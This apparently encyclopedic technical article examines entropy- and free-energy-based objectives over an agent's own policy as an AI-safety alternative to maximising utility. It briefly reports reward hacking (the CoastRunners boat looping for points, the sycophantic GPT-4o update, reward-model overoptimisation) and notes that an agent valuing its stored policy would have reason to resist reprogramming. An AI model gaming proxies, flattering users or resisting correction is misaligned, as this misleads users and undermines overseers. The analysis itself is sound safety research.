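# Maximum-Entropy and Free-Energy Objectives over an Agent's Own Policy

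## Background: policies, utilities, entropy and proxy goals

Maximum-entropy and free-energy objectives specify how an agent should behave. In decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a robot, a trading program or an animal. In most theories of agency, the agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each state or history of the world, and a rational agent maximizes the average of that number. Maximum-entropy and free-energy objectives also score the agent's policy, and some score only the policy. A policy is the rule that gives, for each situation, a probability for each available action. The objectives can favor policies that keep those probabilities spread out or that stay close to some default way of behaving.

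Part of the interest in such objectives comes from AI safety. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the function they give an agent is only a proxy, and an agent that optimises a proxy hard can do damage. If the danger comes from scoring the world, could an agent optimise a property of its own policy instead?

The question arises from a proposal by SatisfIA, a volunteer research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. In 2024 Heitzig and colleagues adopted the working hypothesis that nobody should let a highly capable AI maximise any function of the world's state or trajectory. They added in parentheses that they might still allow "some form of constrained maximization of entropy or minimization of free energy", because these are functions of a probabilistic policy and not of the world. They explain in a footnote that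 they mean both terms in the information-theoretic sense. The hypothesis is a premise that the project asks its readers to adopt, not a result.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. It can go by the street, which always gets it there on time, or cut through the park. The park usually gets it there early, but one time in five the robot ends up in the mud, where it can either push on and arrive late or call for help and abandon the delivery. Let the utility be 10 for an early parcel, 6 for a punctual one, 2 for a late one and 0 for none.

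This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states (the depot, the mud, the places where the errand ends), a set of actions, a starting state, rewards, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. Many versions add a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, but this errand is short enough not to need one.

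If the robot now tosses a fair coin at each of its two decisions, this policy and the environment together determine the probability of each trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions.

| Trajectory | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Street, arrives on time | 0.50 | 6 |
| Park, arrives early | 0.40 | 10 |
| Park, mud, pushes on, arrives late | 0.05 | 2 |
| Park, mud, calls for help | 0.05 | 0 |

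The expected utility of the policy is the average utility, with each trajectory weighted by its probability: 0.50 × 6 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.1. If the robot always takes the park and always pushes on, its expected utility rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, the highest any policy can reach. This policy is deterministic, with no coin flips. Expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, so some deterministic policy always reaches the maximum.

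The occupancy measure of a policy also describes this behaviour, by recording how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. For the coin-tossing robot, the entries are 0.5 for the street, 0.5 for the park, and 0.05 each for pushing on and for calling from the mud. The entry for pushing on is lower than the policy's probability of 0.5 because the robot reaches the mud on only one errand in ten. Dividing an entry by the total for its state recovers the policy (0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5) for states that the robot visits.

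In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) rely on the fact that multiplying each entry of this measure by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected total reward. Choosing the park brings an average reward of 8, not counting any reward that follows in the mud, so the sum is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 0, which is 7.1 again.

### Entropy and divergence

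Entropy, in Claude Shannon's sense, measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The surprise of an outcome x with probability p(x) is −ln p(x). A certain outcome has zero surprise, an outcome with probability 0.9 has 0.105, and one with probability 0.1 has 2.303. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats, and a two-headed coin has zero. With n options, the maximum entropy is ln n, reached when all are equally likely.

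At the depot, the coin-tossing robot has 0.693 nats of entropy and the robot that maximises expected utility has none. The entropy depends on which distribution goes into the formula. For the four trajectories in the table it is 1.013 nats, some of which comes from the park, where chance decides whether the robot gets stuck.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

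D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Here q will usually be a default policy, and the objective penalises departures from it. Suppose the default is a fair coin and the agent moves to a 90/10 split. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. Moving from a 90/10 default to a fair coin gives 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It becomes infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the default, which makes it useful for forbidding actions.

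When the default q gives all n actions equal probability, D(p‖q) equals ln n − H(p). In the example above, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Maximising the entropy of a single choice is therefore the same as minimising its divergence from a uniform default.

### When the utility function is a stand-in

The robot's utilities were assumed to be correct. Real designers work with a proxy utility, a function that stands in for what they want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the now-standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although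 it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It applies to products as well as games. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, so the ratings are only part of the explanation.

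A proxy can be informative and still fail when an optimiser maximises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A text generator gives one of three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third answer, and its scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly and goes wrong only on the rare answer, which has the lowest quality but the highest score.

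In best-of-n sampling, an optimiser draws n answers from this generator and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The averages are as follows.

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping the third answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

As the number of draws increases, the proxy score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at four draws. Quality improves at first because optimisation mostly filters out the mediocre answer. Beyond four draws, the extra search mainly finds the rare bad answer, and by twenty draws the generator is slightly worse than it was with no optimisation.

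Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this pattern in language models. A reward model is a program trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. These proxy scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. No person judged the outputs, so the experiment does not measure any mismatch between the large model and human intentions.

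Noise alone explains some of the widening gap. Suppose true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average in true quality, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points above. The shortfall doubles, but quality still improves. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same account of current systems.

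Leaving something out of a proxy goal also does damage. If the robot's score omits the park's flower beds, a route that flattens them to save one second scores higher. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that optimisation will sacrifice any amount of an omitted feature for an arbitrarily small gain in the proxy.

Over-optimising a proxy does not always make the goal decline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that it can be either useless or harmful, depending on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes extreme values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome also depends on how this gap is related to the goal, and works through a case in which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy reaches its maximum.

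In small simulated decision problems, Karwowski and colleagues found a rise followed by a fall in 19.3 per cent of experiments. They explain this using the set of possible occupancy measures, which forms a solid with flat faces. An optimiser moves through the solid in the direction of more proxy reward until it hits a face. It then has to move along the face, which can lead away from the true goal even though the original direction did not.

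How far a proxy can usefully be optimised also depends on the data used to learn it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures optimisation by KL divergence from the starting policy. In its model, the achievable gain in true reward grows with the square root of that divergence, until the divergence reaches a limit that depends on the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Ten times as much data therefore raises the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

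*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes provably leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour remains safe. Random behaviour seldom achieves much, except on tasks as forgiving as the robot's. But the paper also finds that constraining capability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes, which gives some reason to consider objectives that constrain a policy.

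Such objectives fall into three main families. Expected utility with a divergence penalty keeps the utility function but penalizes the agent for departing from its default policy. In the three-answer example, committing to the rare bad answer moves the generator 3.9 nats from its default policy, while committing to the best answer moves it only 0.7. Path entropy replaces the utility function with the spread of future trajectories that a policy produces in its environment. Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory of perception and action rooted in neuroscience. It scores a plan by its distance from preferred outcomes together with its expected uncertainty, and the agent seeks the plan with the lowest score.

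## What it means for an objective to depend on the policy

In a fixed environment, every objective is a function of the policy, even expected utility, because the robot's average score changes with its behaviour. To distinguish scoring the policy from scoring the world, we therefore need a narrower definition, one that can be tested exactly. An objective is policy-dependent if it cannot be written as the average of a fixed trajectory score over the trajectories that a policy produces.

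### The mixture test

Take any two policies and let the agent toss a coin at the outset to decide which one to follow to the end. The probability of each trajectory is then the average of its probabilities under the two policies. Since expected utility weights fixed scores by these probabilities, the mixture is worth the average of the two values:

J(½P + ½Q) = ½J(P) + ½J(Q)

Here J is the objective, and P and Q are the two distributions over trajectories. For a biased coin, the weights in the equation are the coin's probabilities. If the equation holds for every pair of policies and every coin, the objective is linear in the distribution over trajectories, and some utility function over trajectories produces it. If the equation fails for even one pair, no such utility function exists.

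The delivery robot example shows why the coin toss has to come at the start. Always taking the street is worth 6, and taking the park and pushing on through any mud is worth 8.4, so a single toss between them is worth 7.2. Tossing a new coin at each decision is worth only 7.1, because the robot then sometimes calls for help from the mud. Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, also treat a long series of decisions as one choice among complete policies, a method game theorists introduced in the 1940s.

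Because of this linearity, some deterministic policy always maximises expected utility, as an average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. Entropy, by contrast, is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies.

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes worth 1 and 0.9, and its objective is expected utility plus 0.1 times the entropy of its choice. If it takes the first route with probability p, the objective is

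J(p) = p + 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1 H(p)

The slope of this curve is 0.1 − 0.1 ln[p/(1 − p)]. It is zero when the odds of taking the first route are e to 1, so p is e/(e + 1), or about 0.731.

| Chance of the first route | Expected utility | 0.1 × entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.033 | 1.023 |
| 0.731 | 0.973 | 0.058 | 1.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.069 | 1.019 |
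| 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |

The fair coin has a value of 1.019 under this objective, more than either route alone, whereas its value under a linear objective would be 0.95, halfway between the two routes. The agent also never rules out a route completely. If the second route were worth nothing, the agent would still take it about once in 22,000 errands.

An objective can fail the test without giving the agent any reason to randomise. Suppose the agent maximises its average utility minus the variance of that utility. Choosing between the same two routes with a fair coin then scores 0.9475, slightly less than the routes' average of 0.95, so the objective is not linear, but the agent still always takes the first route.

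### The independence axiom

Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between lotteries obey a few axioms ranks them by expected utility. In the usual modern statement, one of these axioms is independence, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

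Let A be the first route and B the second. The agent with the entropy bonus prefers A, worth 1, to B, worth 0.9. Now let C also be A. A coin toss between A and C is just A, worth 1, while a coin toss between B and C is worth 1.019. Independence requires the agent to prefer the first toss, but the agent prefers the second. Adeney (2026) explains in *Motivating Mixtures* that the axiom puts a mixture's value between the values of its components, so an agent that obeys it cannot strictly prefer the mixture to both.

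An agent can violate independence and expected utility without having any reason to randomize. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Dekel, 1986) replaces independence with the weaker requirement that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of them. The entropy bonus violates even this requirement, because with two routes worth 1 each, a fair coin toss between them is worth 1.069.

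It also matters who tosses the coin. The agent scores 1.019 if it tosses the coin itself, but 0.95 if a clerk at the depot tosses it and sends the agent by whichever route comes up, because the agent then makes no choice and gets no entropy bonus. The outcomes have the same probabilities in both cases, so the two cases are the same von Neumann-Morgenstern lottery. This agent is therefore ranking ways of choosing and not just lotteries over outcomes.

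### Deliberate randomisation

Economists arrived at similar mathematics by watching people. Subjects in experiments often give different answers when offered the same choice several times. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) describes an experiment in which most subjects switched answers even though they knew the question would be repeated, and 29 per cent paid to flip a coin.

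One explanation goes back to Machina's *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries* (1985). Someone with stable preferences may randomise on purpose if those preferences favour mixtures. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a full model. Its agent randomises only to get a better lottery over final outcomes, and does not care how that lottery comes about.

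Fudenberg and colleagues attach the extra term to the choice probabilities themselves. Their agent maximises

Σ [u(x) p(x) − c(p(x))]

where u(x) is the utility of option x, p(x) is the probability of choosing it, and c is a convex cost. With c(p) = 0.1 p ln p, this is the two-route objective. In general, an entropy cost gives the logit rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its scaled utility.

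The two models predict different behavior if the second route is listed twice, under two names. The logit agent then has three options, and its chance of taking the first route falls from 0.731 to 0.576, although there is no new route. The agent in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model would not react, except perhaps to break a tie, because the duplicate adds no new lottery over outcomes.

They also differ when an option disappears. Suppose an agent maximizes the product of two expected utilities, one for speed and one for safety. Option X scores 4 for speed and 1 for safety, Y scores 1 and 4, and Z scores 2.4 on both. With all three available, the agent does best by tossing a fair coin between X and Y, which gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Without Y, the agent mostly chooses Z, and its chance of choosing X drops from 50 per cent to 11 per cent, because Y is no longer there to offset X's low safety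 score. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, removing an option never makes any remaining option less likely.

Adeney tested whether people like mixtures or just choose noisily, in an online study of 900 people. They first chose a mixture of two lotteries, and later chose how to divide the weight between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made. Somebody who wanted the mixture should put nearly all the weight on it the second time, while somebody with a noisy preference for one lottery should lean the same way again. About half of the mixtures gave some weight to both lotteries. Of these, at least 75 per cent fitted noisy choice, while fewer than 15 per cent of observations fitted a liking for mixtures. These results are poor support for reading an entropy bonus as a description of human taste, though a machine can still be built with one.

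Many who use the extra term interpret it as a penalty for the effort of deciding, not as a taste for lotteries. In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, Mattsson and Weibull (2000) assume that a decision maker must make an effort to bring about the outcome it wants, and they subtract the disutility of that effort from its objective. One form of this disutility yields the logit rule. In *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, Ortega (2024) describes the divergence from a default policy as a tax on the mental effort of moving from a prior belief to a choice. The next section derives the formula.

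On this reading, the agent's comparisons of outcomes satisfy independence. It takes the worse route 27 per cent of the time because always taking the better one would add 0.027 in utility but require 0.058 more effort.

An agent that accounts for the resources it uses in deciding has a new function to maximise, utility minus a penalty for those resources, and maximising that function also takes resources. Ortega and colleagues avoid this regress by supposing that the agent tries to maximise utility alone and runs out of resources. An observer can then describe the result as a trade-off between utility and resource use, although the agent was only trying to maximise utility. The difference matters to a designer because an agent programmed with an entropy bonus will keep randomising however long it thinks, while an interrupted maximiser will randomise less as it gets more time.

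In another reading, the agent is cautious about its payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine that a malevolent Nature adds a bonus to each option after seeing the agent's probabilities. Nature wants the agent's payoff to be low but is penalised for keeping the bonuses small, so it puts the larger ones on options that the agent rarely takes. In the two-route example, the bonuses are 0.031 and 0.131, which make both routes worth 1.031, so the agent cannot gain by shifting its probabilities. Ortega and Lee prove a matching result for divergence from a default policy. The optimal probabilities are the same whether the agent likes randomising, finds that precision takes effort, or fears Nature, so its choices alone cannot show which reading is right.

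### Actions, paths and sums

The argument over who tosses the coin points to a distinction among policy-dependent objectives. Some depend only on action probabilities. A program can compute the entropy of the robot's choice at the depot, or the divergence of that choice from a default, without knowing where the street or the park leads.

Other objectives are functions of the distribution over states or paths that the policy produces. Path entropy and the hedging preferences of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' agent are examples. The agent needs a model of the world to evaluate these objectives before acting, because the same action probabilities produce different paths in different environments. Some objectives add a utility to either kind, as in the two-route example.

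The delivery robot example shows the difference. The table gives the optimal probability of taking the park route under four objectives, first when the park leads to mud one time in five, as before, and then when it leads to mud two times in five. In the mud, all three entropy objectives make the robot choose between its two actions with equal probability.

| Objective | Mud 1 time in 5 | Mud 2 times in 5 |
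|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 100% | 100% |
| Action entropy, each decision scored separately | 50% | 50% |
| Action entropy, added up over the errand | 53% | 57% |
| Path entropy | 65% | 72% |

If action entropy is scored separately for each decision, the mud has no effect on it. A designer of an agent that makes many decisions might naturally add it up along the way instead, and the mud then affects the total. The robot now leans towards the park because getting stuck gives it a second decision to randomise. Path entropy makes the park even more attractive because it also counts the uncertainty about whether the robot will get stuck.

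SatisfIA's description of entropy and free energy as functions of the policy and not of the world is therefore strictly true only for functions of action probabilities alone. Such functions are of little use by themselves, because maximising action entropy at each decision makes a robot choose uniformly at random, and minimising divergence from a default policy makes it follow that policy. Once a designer adds a utility or a constraint on expected results, the objective depends on consequences again.

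Reinforcement learning researchers study many of these objectives under the names convex reinforcement learning and general-utility reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a linear function of the occupancy measure. The convex version also allows concave functions, such as the entropy of the occupancy measure or its closeness to that of a human demonstrator, and the general-utility version allows non-concave functions too. No fixed reward can replace a nonlinear function across all policies, but the function's gradient at any one policy can serve as a temporary reward. For entropy, this reward is highest for the states and actions that the agent rarely visits, and it changes as the policy changes.

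### When the policy is part of the world

All of this assumes a boundary between the policy and the world. A real robot stores its policy in a memory chip, which is part of the world, so a utility function can depend on what the chip holds. It could assign a utility of 1.031 to every history in which the chip holds the probability 0.731, 1.019 to every history in which it holds 0.5, and corresponding values for other probabilities. An ordinary expected-utility agent would then prefer the same policy that the entropy bonus favours.

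The objective now passes the mixture test. If a factory tosses a coin to decide whether to build a robot that always takes the first route or one that always takes the second, the toss is worth 0.95. A robot that tosses its own coin is worth 1.019, and it produces different histories because its chip is different. So whether an objective is policy-dependent depends on how much a trajectory records, and the term has a clear meaning only when trajectories leave out the agent's own workings. SatisfIA's framework leaves them out by treating agent and environment as entirely separate, which the project acknowledges is a simplification.

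The two versions of the goal could also lead to different behavior. An agent that values what is on the chip has a reason to stop people from reprogramming it, but an agent that merely scores its probabilities before each choice gets no such reason from the score.

Suppose a thief also reads the program on the chip and waits on whichever route the robot is more likely to take. The parcel is worth 1 if it gets through and 0 otherwise. Each deterministic policy is then worth 0, while choosing the route with a fair coin is worth 0.5, so an agent that cares only about parcels strictly prefers to randomise. Ortega and Lee note that a deterministic optimum is guaranteed for expected utility but not in game theory. The objective is still linear in the distribution over trajectories, but mixing two policies no longer mixes their trajectory distributions, because the thief responds to the mixture.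 Randomising therefore does not prove that an agent's objective depends on its policy.

### When the dice are a table

Computers usually make random choices using pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed rule generates from a starting value. Suppose the robot has a long table of such numbers between 0 and 1, takes the first route whenever the next entry is below 0.731, and can read the whole table in advance.

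Over many errands the robot takes the first route about 73 per cent of the time, as before. Each choice has an entropy of 0.582 nats for someone who has not seen the table, but zero for the robot, because the table determines every choice. Both values are correct because the two observers have different probability distributions.

A designer who adds an entropy bonus must therefore specify whose uncertainty counts. If the bonus applies to the probabilities that the program computes before consulting the table, the robot receives the full bonus, but a thief with a copy of the table will catch the robot every time. Ortega and colleagues describe a similar weakness in search, where an agent that inspects its options in a fixed order is vulnerable to an adversary who rearranges their utilities. Inspecting the options in a random order protects the agent.

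If the robot can choose when to draw a number from the table, it might skip entries until one sends it by the better route. It would then take that route on every errand, although its program would report a probability of 0.731 at every draw. Conditioning the entropy on everything the robot can read would prevent this, but the robot would then receive no bonus unless it had access to a real source of chance.

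### Does everything maximise something?

It is mathematically true that any behaviour maximises some function chosen afterwards, and a sceptic might conclude that the distinction is therefore empty. Ortega and Lee accept that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective which that policy optimises, and they conclude that "optimal" only ever means optimal for a given objective. For a deterministic policy, the objective can simply score 1 for every trajectory in which the agent does exactly what the policy prescribes, and 0 for the rest.

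A utility function invented afterwards can make a randomised policy optimal, but not uniquely optimal. A utility under which the 0.731 policy is optimal must assign equal value to the two routes, since otherwise the agent would do better by always taking the higher-valued one. But if the routes are equal, every other split is optimal too. Only an objective that depends on the probabilities can make the 0.731 split the unique optimum.

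A function chosen after seeing what the agent does also can't be used to predict its behaviour. The agent with the entropy bonus, by contrast, will take the first route 88 per cent of the time if the gap between the routes doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Fudenberg and colleagues show that observed choices can rule out their whole family of objectives if the utility and cost are held fixed across menus of options. No objective in the family fits an agent that chooses x more often than y from one menu and y more often than x from another.

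SatisfIA answers the sceptic differently, defining a maximiser by the algorithm it runs. A maximiser takes in an objective function, uses an optimisation procedure to find, at least approximately, the action with the highest predicted value, and then takes that action. The project notes that without this condition every agent would count as a maximiser. Even a thermostat would count, because someone could write down a function that its switching maximises.

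The definition suits the project's goal of decision algorithms that engineers write by hand and can inspect. It is harder to apply to a large neural network, whose training may have produced a search procedure that nobody has identified. An agent could also cause other agents to maximise something without maximising anything itself, a gap acknowledged in the project and left for later work.

The definition also does not measure how strongly an agent selects for high utility. Ortega and Lee point out that a program can sample from the policy that maximises free energy without evaluating every option. For the two routes, it can propose one by tossing a fair coin. It always accepts the first route, but accepts the second with probability 0.368 and otherwise tosses again. This program takes the first route 73.1 per cent of the time, exactly the optimal split, without searching for a maximum.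 Lowering the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the acceptance probability to about 1 in 22,000. The program then takes the better route on all but about one errand in 22,000, still without any search.

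## Expected utility with a cost for departing from a default policy

The entropy bonus in the two-route example had an arbitrary weight of 0.1, and nothing so far explains why the bonus should use Shannon's entropy rather than some other measure of spread. Ortega and Braun (2012) offer an explanation in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, where they derive an objective from the resources an agent uses to make a decision.

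### Why the cost is a logarithm

Suppose an agent narrows eight equally likely routes to four, and then to one. Ortega and Braun require the cost of such narrowing to depend only on how probable the remaining options were at the outset, to have the same total whether the agent narrows in stages or all at once, and to be higher for a less probable set of options.

Write f(p) for the cost of narrowing to a set of options with probability p. Going from eight routes to four costs f(1/2), going from four to one costs f(1/4), and going straight from eight to one costs f(1/8). The totals must match, so f(1/8) = f(1/2) + f(1/4), and in general f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only a logarithm satisfies this for all probabilities:

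f(p) = −(1/β) ln p

Here β is a positive constant called the inverse temperature. Each halving of the options adds 0.693/β to the penalty, however many there were to start with.

This cost is modeled on a gas molecule in a box. Using a piston to confine the molecule to a fraction p of its original space takes work proportional to −ln p. Ortega and Braun apply the same reasoning to a coin, a door and a train. Turning a train around fixes as much information as turning over a coin but takes far more effort, so each device needs its own conversion factor between information and effort. In a decision, that factor is 1/β, the utility the agent gives up for each nat of departure from its default policy.

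The case for KL divergence depends mainly on the requirement that deciding in stages has the same total cost as deciding all at once. This requirement is open to doubt, because a clever search might save effort by splitting a decision up. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, drop it. They require only that the cost rises whenever the agent becomes less uncertain relative to its starting point, a condition many measures meet. They prove that KL divergence is the only one of these measures, up to scale, for which stages make no difference. For a large family of the others, the total cost of deciding in stages is the same or lower. They suggest that KL divergence might therefore be the minimum cost that remains even with the best strategy, but they leave open which assumptions would guarantee this.

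### The objective and its solution

Let p₀ be the agent's default policy, the probabilities with which it would act if it did no deciding at all. By the logarithmic rule, settling on option x costs −(1/β) ln p₀(x). Now give each option a utility U(x), and let that utility reduce the option's cost. Converting the reduced costs back into probabilities gives a new policy:

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

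The number Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) over all options, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximises the decision free energy, which is expected utility minus a charge for leaving the default:

F[p] = E[U] − (1/β) D(p‖p₀)

The proof takes one line. Substituting the formula for p* turns the objective into

F[p] = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) D(p‖p*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the only policy that maximises the objective, and the maximum value is (1/β) ln Z. The name "free energy" comes from physics, where the sign is reversed and systems minimise it. Active inference has a "variational free energy" with similar mathematics, but it measures how well a model explains observations.

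An agent has three options with utilities 0, 1 and 2, a uniform default, and β = 1. The exponentials of the utilities are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, so the probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Expected utility is 1.575. The divergence from the default is 0.266 nats, which leaves a value of 1.309. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | Chances of options worth 0, 1 and 2 | Expected utility | Divergence (nats) | Value |
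|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.186, 0.307, 0.506 | 1.320 | 0.078 | 1.163 |
| 1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 |
| 3 | 0.002, 0.047, 0.950 | 1.948 | 0.892 | 1.651 |
| Towards infinity | 0, 0, 1 | 2.000 | 1.099 | 2.000 |

As β approaches zero, the agent's policy approaches its default and the value approaches the default's expected utility. As β grows without limit, the policy approaches always taking the best option and the value approaches the highest utility. A negative β shifts the agent's choices towards the worst option, which is useful for modelling an opponent.

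The default matters as much as the utilities, because each extra unit of utility multiplies an option's default odds by e^β. If the default in the example were 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the agent would still choose the worthless option 74 per cent of the time and the best one only 6 per cent.

Gottwald and Braun consider an agent that uses a single default policy for many tasks. The best default is then the average of the policies the agent ends up using across the tasks. Suppose a robot must turn left on 70 per cent of mornings and right on the others, and β is so high that it never errs. Its average divergence from a 70/30 default is 0.611 nats, compared with 0.693 from a uniform default.

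The solution also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior and exp(βU) in place of the likelihood. Gottwald and Braun show that Bayesian updating is an exact special case, in which the utility of a hypothesis is its average log-likelihood per data point and β is the number of data points.

### An effort limit or a required utility

The same formula solves two other problems: maximizing expected utility while keeping the agent's divergence from the default below a limit, and minimizing that divergence while keeping expected utility above a floor. Gottwald and Braun compare the first to an author who improves an article until the deadline, and the second to a student who does just enough to pass.

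If the default is uniform, minimising divergence maximises entropy, so the student is as random as the required utility permits. In the example with β = 1, the maximum entropy at an expected utility of 1.575 is 0.832 nats. Mixing only the best and worst options to reach the same expected utility would give 0.517 nats. SatisfIA's "constrained maximization of entropy" resembles the student's problem, since an aspiration replaces a quantity to maximise.

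These readings give the same policy on any one problem but can give different policies when the problem changes. If every utility in the example is multiplied by ten and β stays at 1, the agent takes the best option more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If the agent instead has a fixed limit of 0.266 nats, its policy does not change, because larger utilities do not raise the limit. A designer who fixes β therefore makes how far the agent moves from its default depend on the scale of the utilities.

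### Many decisions in a row

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation makes the value of a state equal to the value of the best action there, counting what follows. When the agent pays for divergence at every decision, the maximum gives way to the formula for the value of a single choice:

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ p₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a))

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

In the soft Bellman equation, V(s) is the value of state s, Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a there, r is the immediate reward, and P gives the probabilities of the next state s′. The agent computes the values backwards from the last decision, then chooses each action with probability proportional to p₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)).

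Suppose the delivery robot has β = 1 and its default at each decision is a fair coin flip. In the mud, pushing on is worth 2 and calling for help is worth 0, so the robot pushes on 88 per cent of the time and the mud has a value of 1.434. The park is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1.434 = 8.287, against 6 for the street, so the robot chooses the park 91 per cent of the time.

The best action in the mud has a value of 2, and the robot gets an average utility of 1.762 there. The value of the mud is 0.328 lower than that average because the cost of the decision is subtracted. Gottwald and Braun conclude that such an agent should compare future decisions by their free energy, not by the utility it expects from them, since a situation that requires careful choosing is worth less than an equally rewarding one that does not.

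Ortega and colleagues let β vary from one decision to the next and also assign a β to the environment's moves. When the environment's β is close to zero, the agent averages over what might happen, as the robot did with the mud. A large negative β makes the agent plan for the worst outcome, as if it were playing against an opponent. A positive β makes it expect favorable outcomes.

### KL control, causal entropy and soft actor-critic

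Researchers in control theory and machine learning reached versions of this recursion from different directions. In KL control, which Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen developed in the 2000s, the agent has no separate list of actions. It sets the probabilities of the next state directly, and pays for their divergence from the passive dynamics, meaning what the system would do if left alone. With z(s) as shorthand for exp(βV(s)), the recursion becomes

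z(s) = exp(βr(s)) Σ p₀(s′|s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it with matrix algebra, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation requires taking a maximum at every state. But it relies on a strong assumption. Ortega and Braun obtain KL control as the case in which the agent controls every random variable, so the agent can bring about anything that could happen by chance if it accepts a KL penalty.

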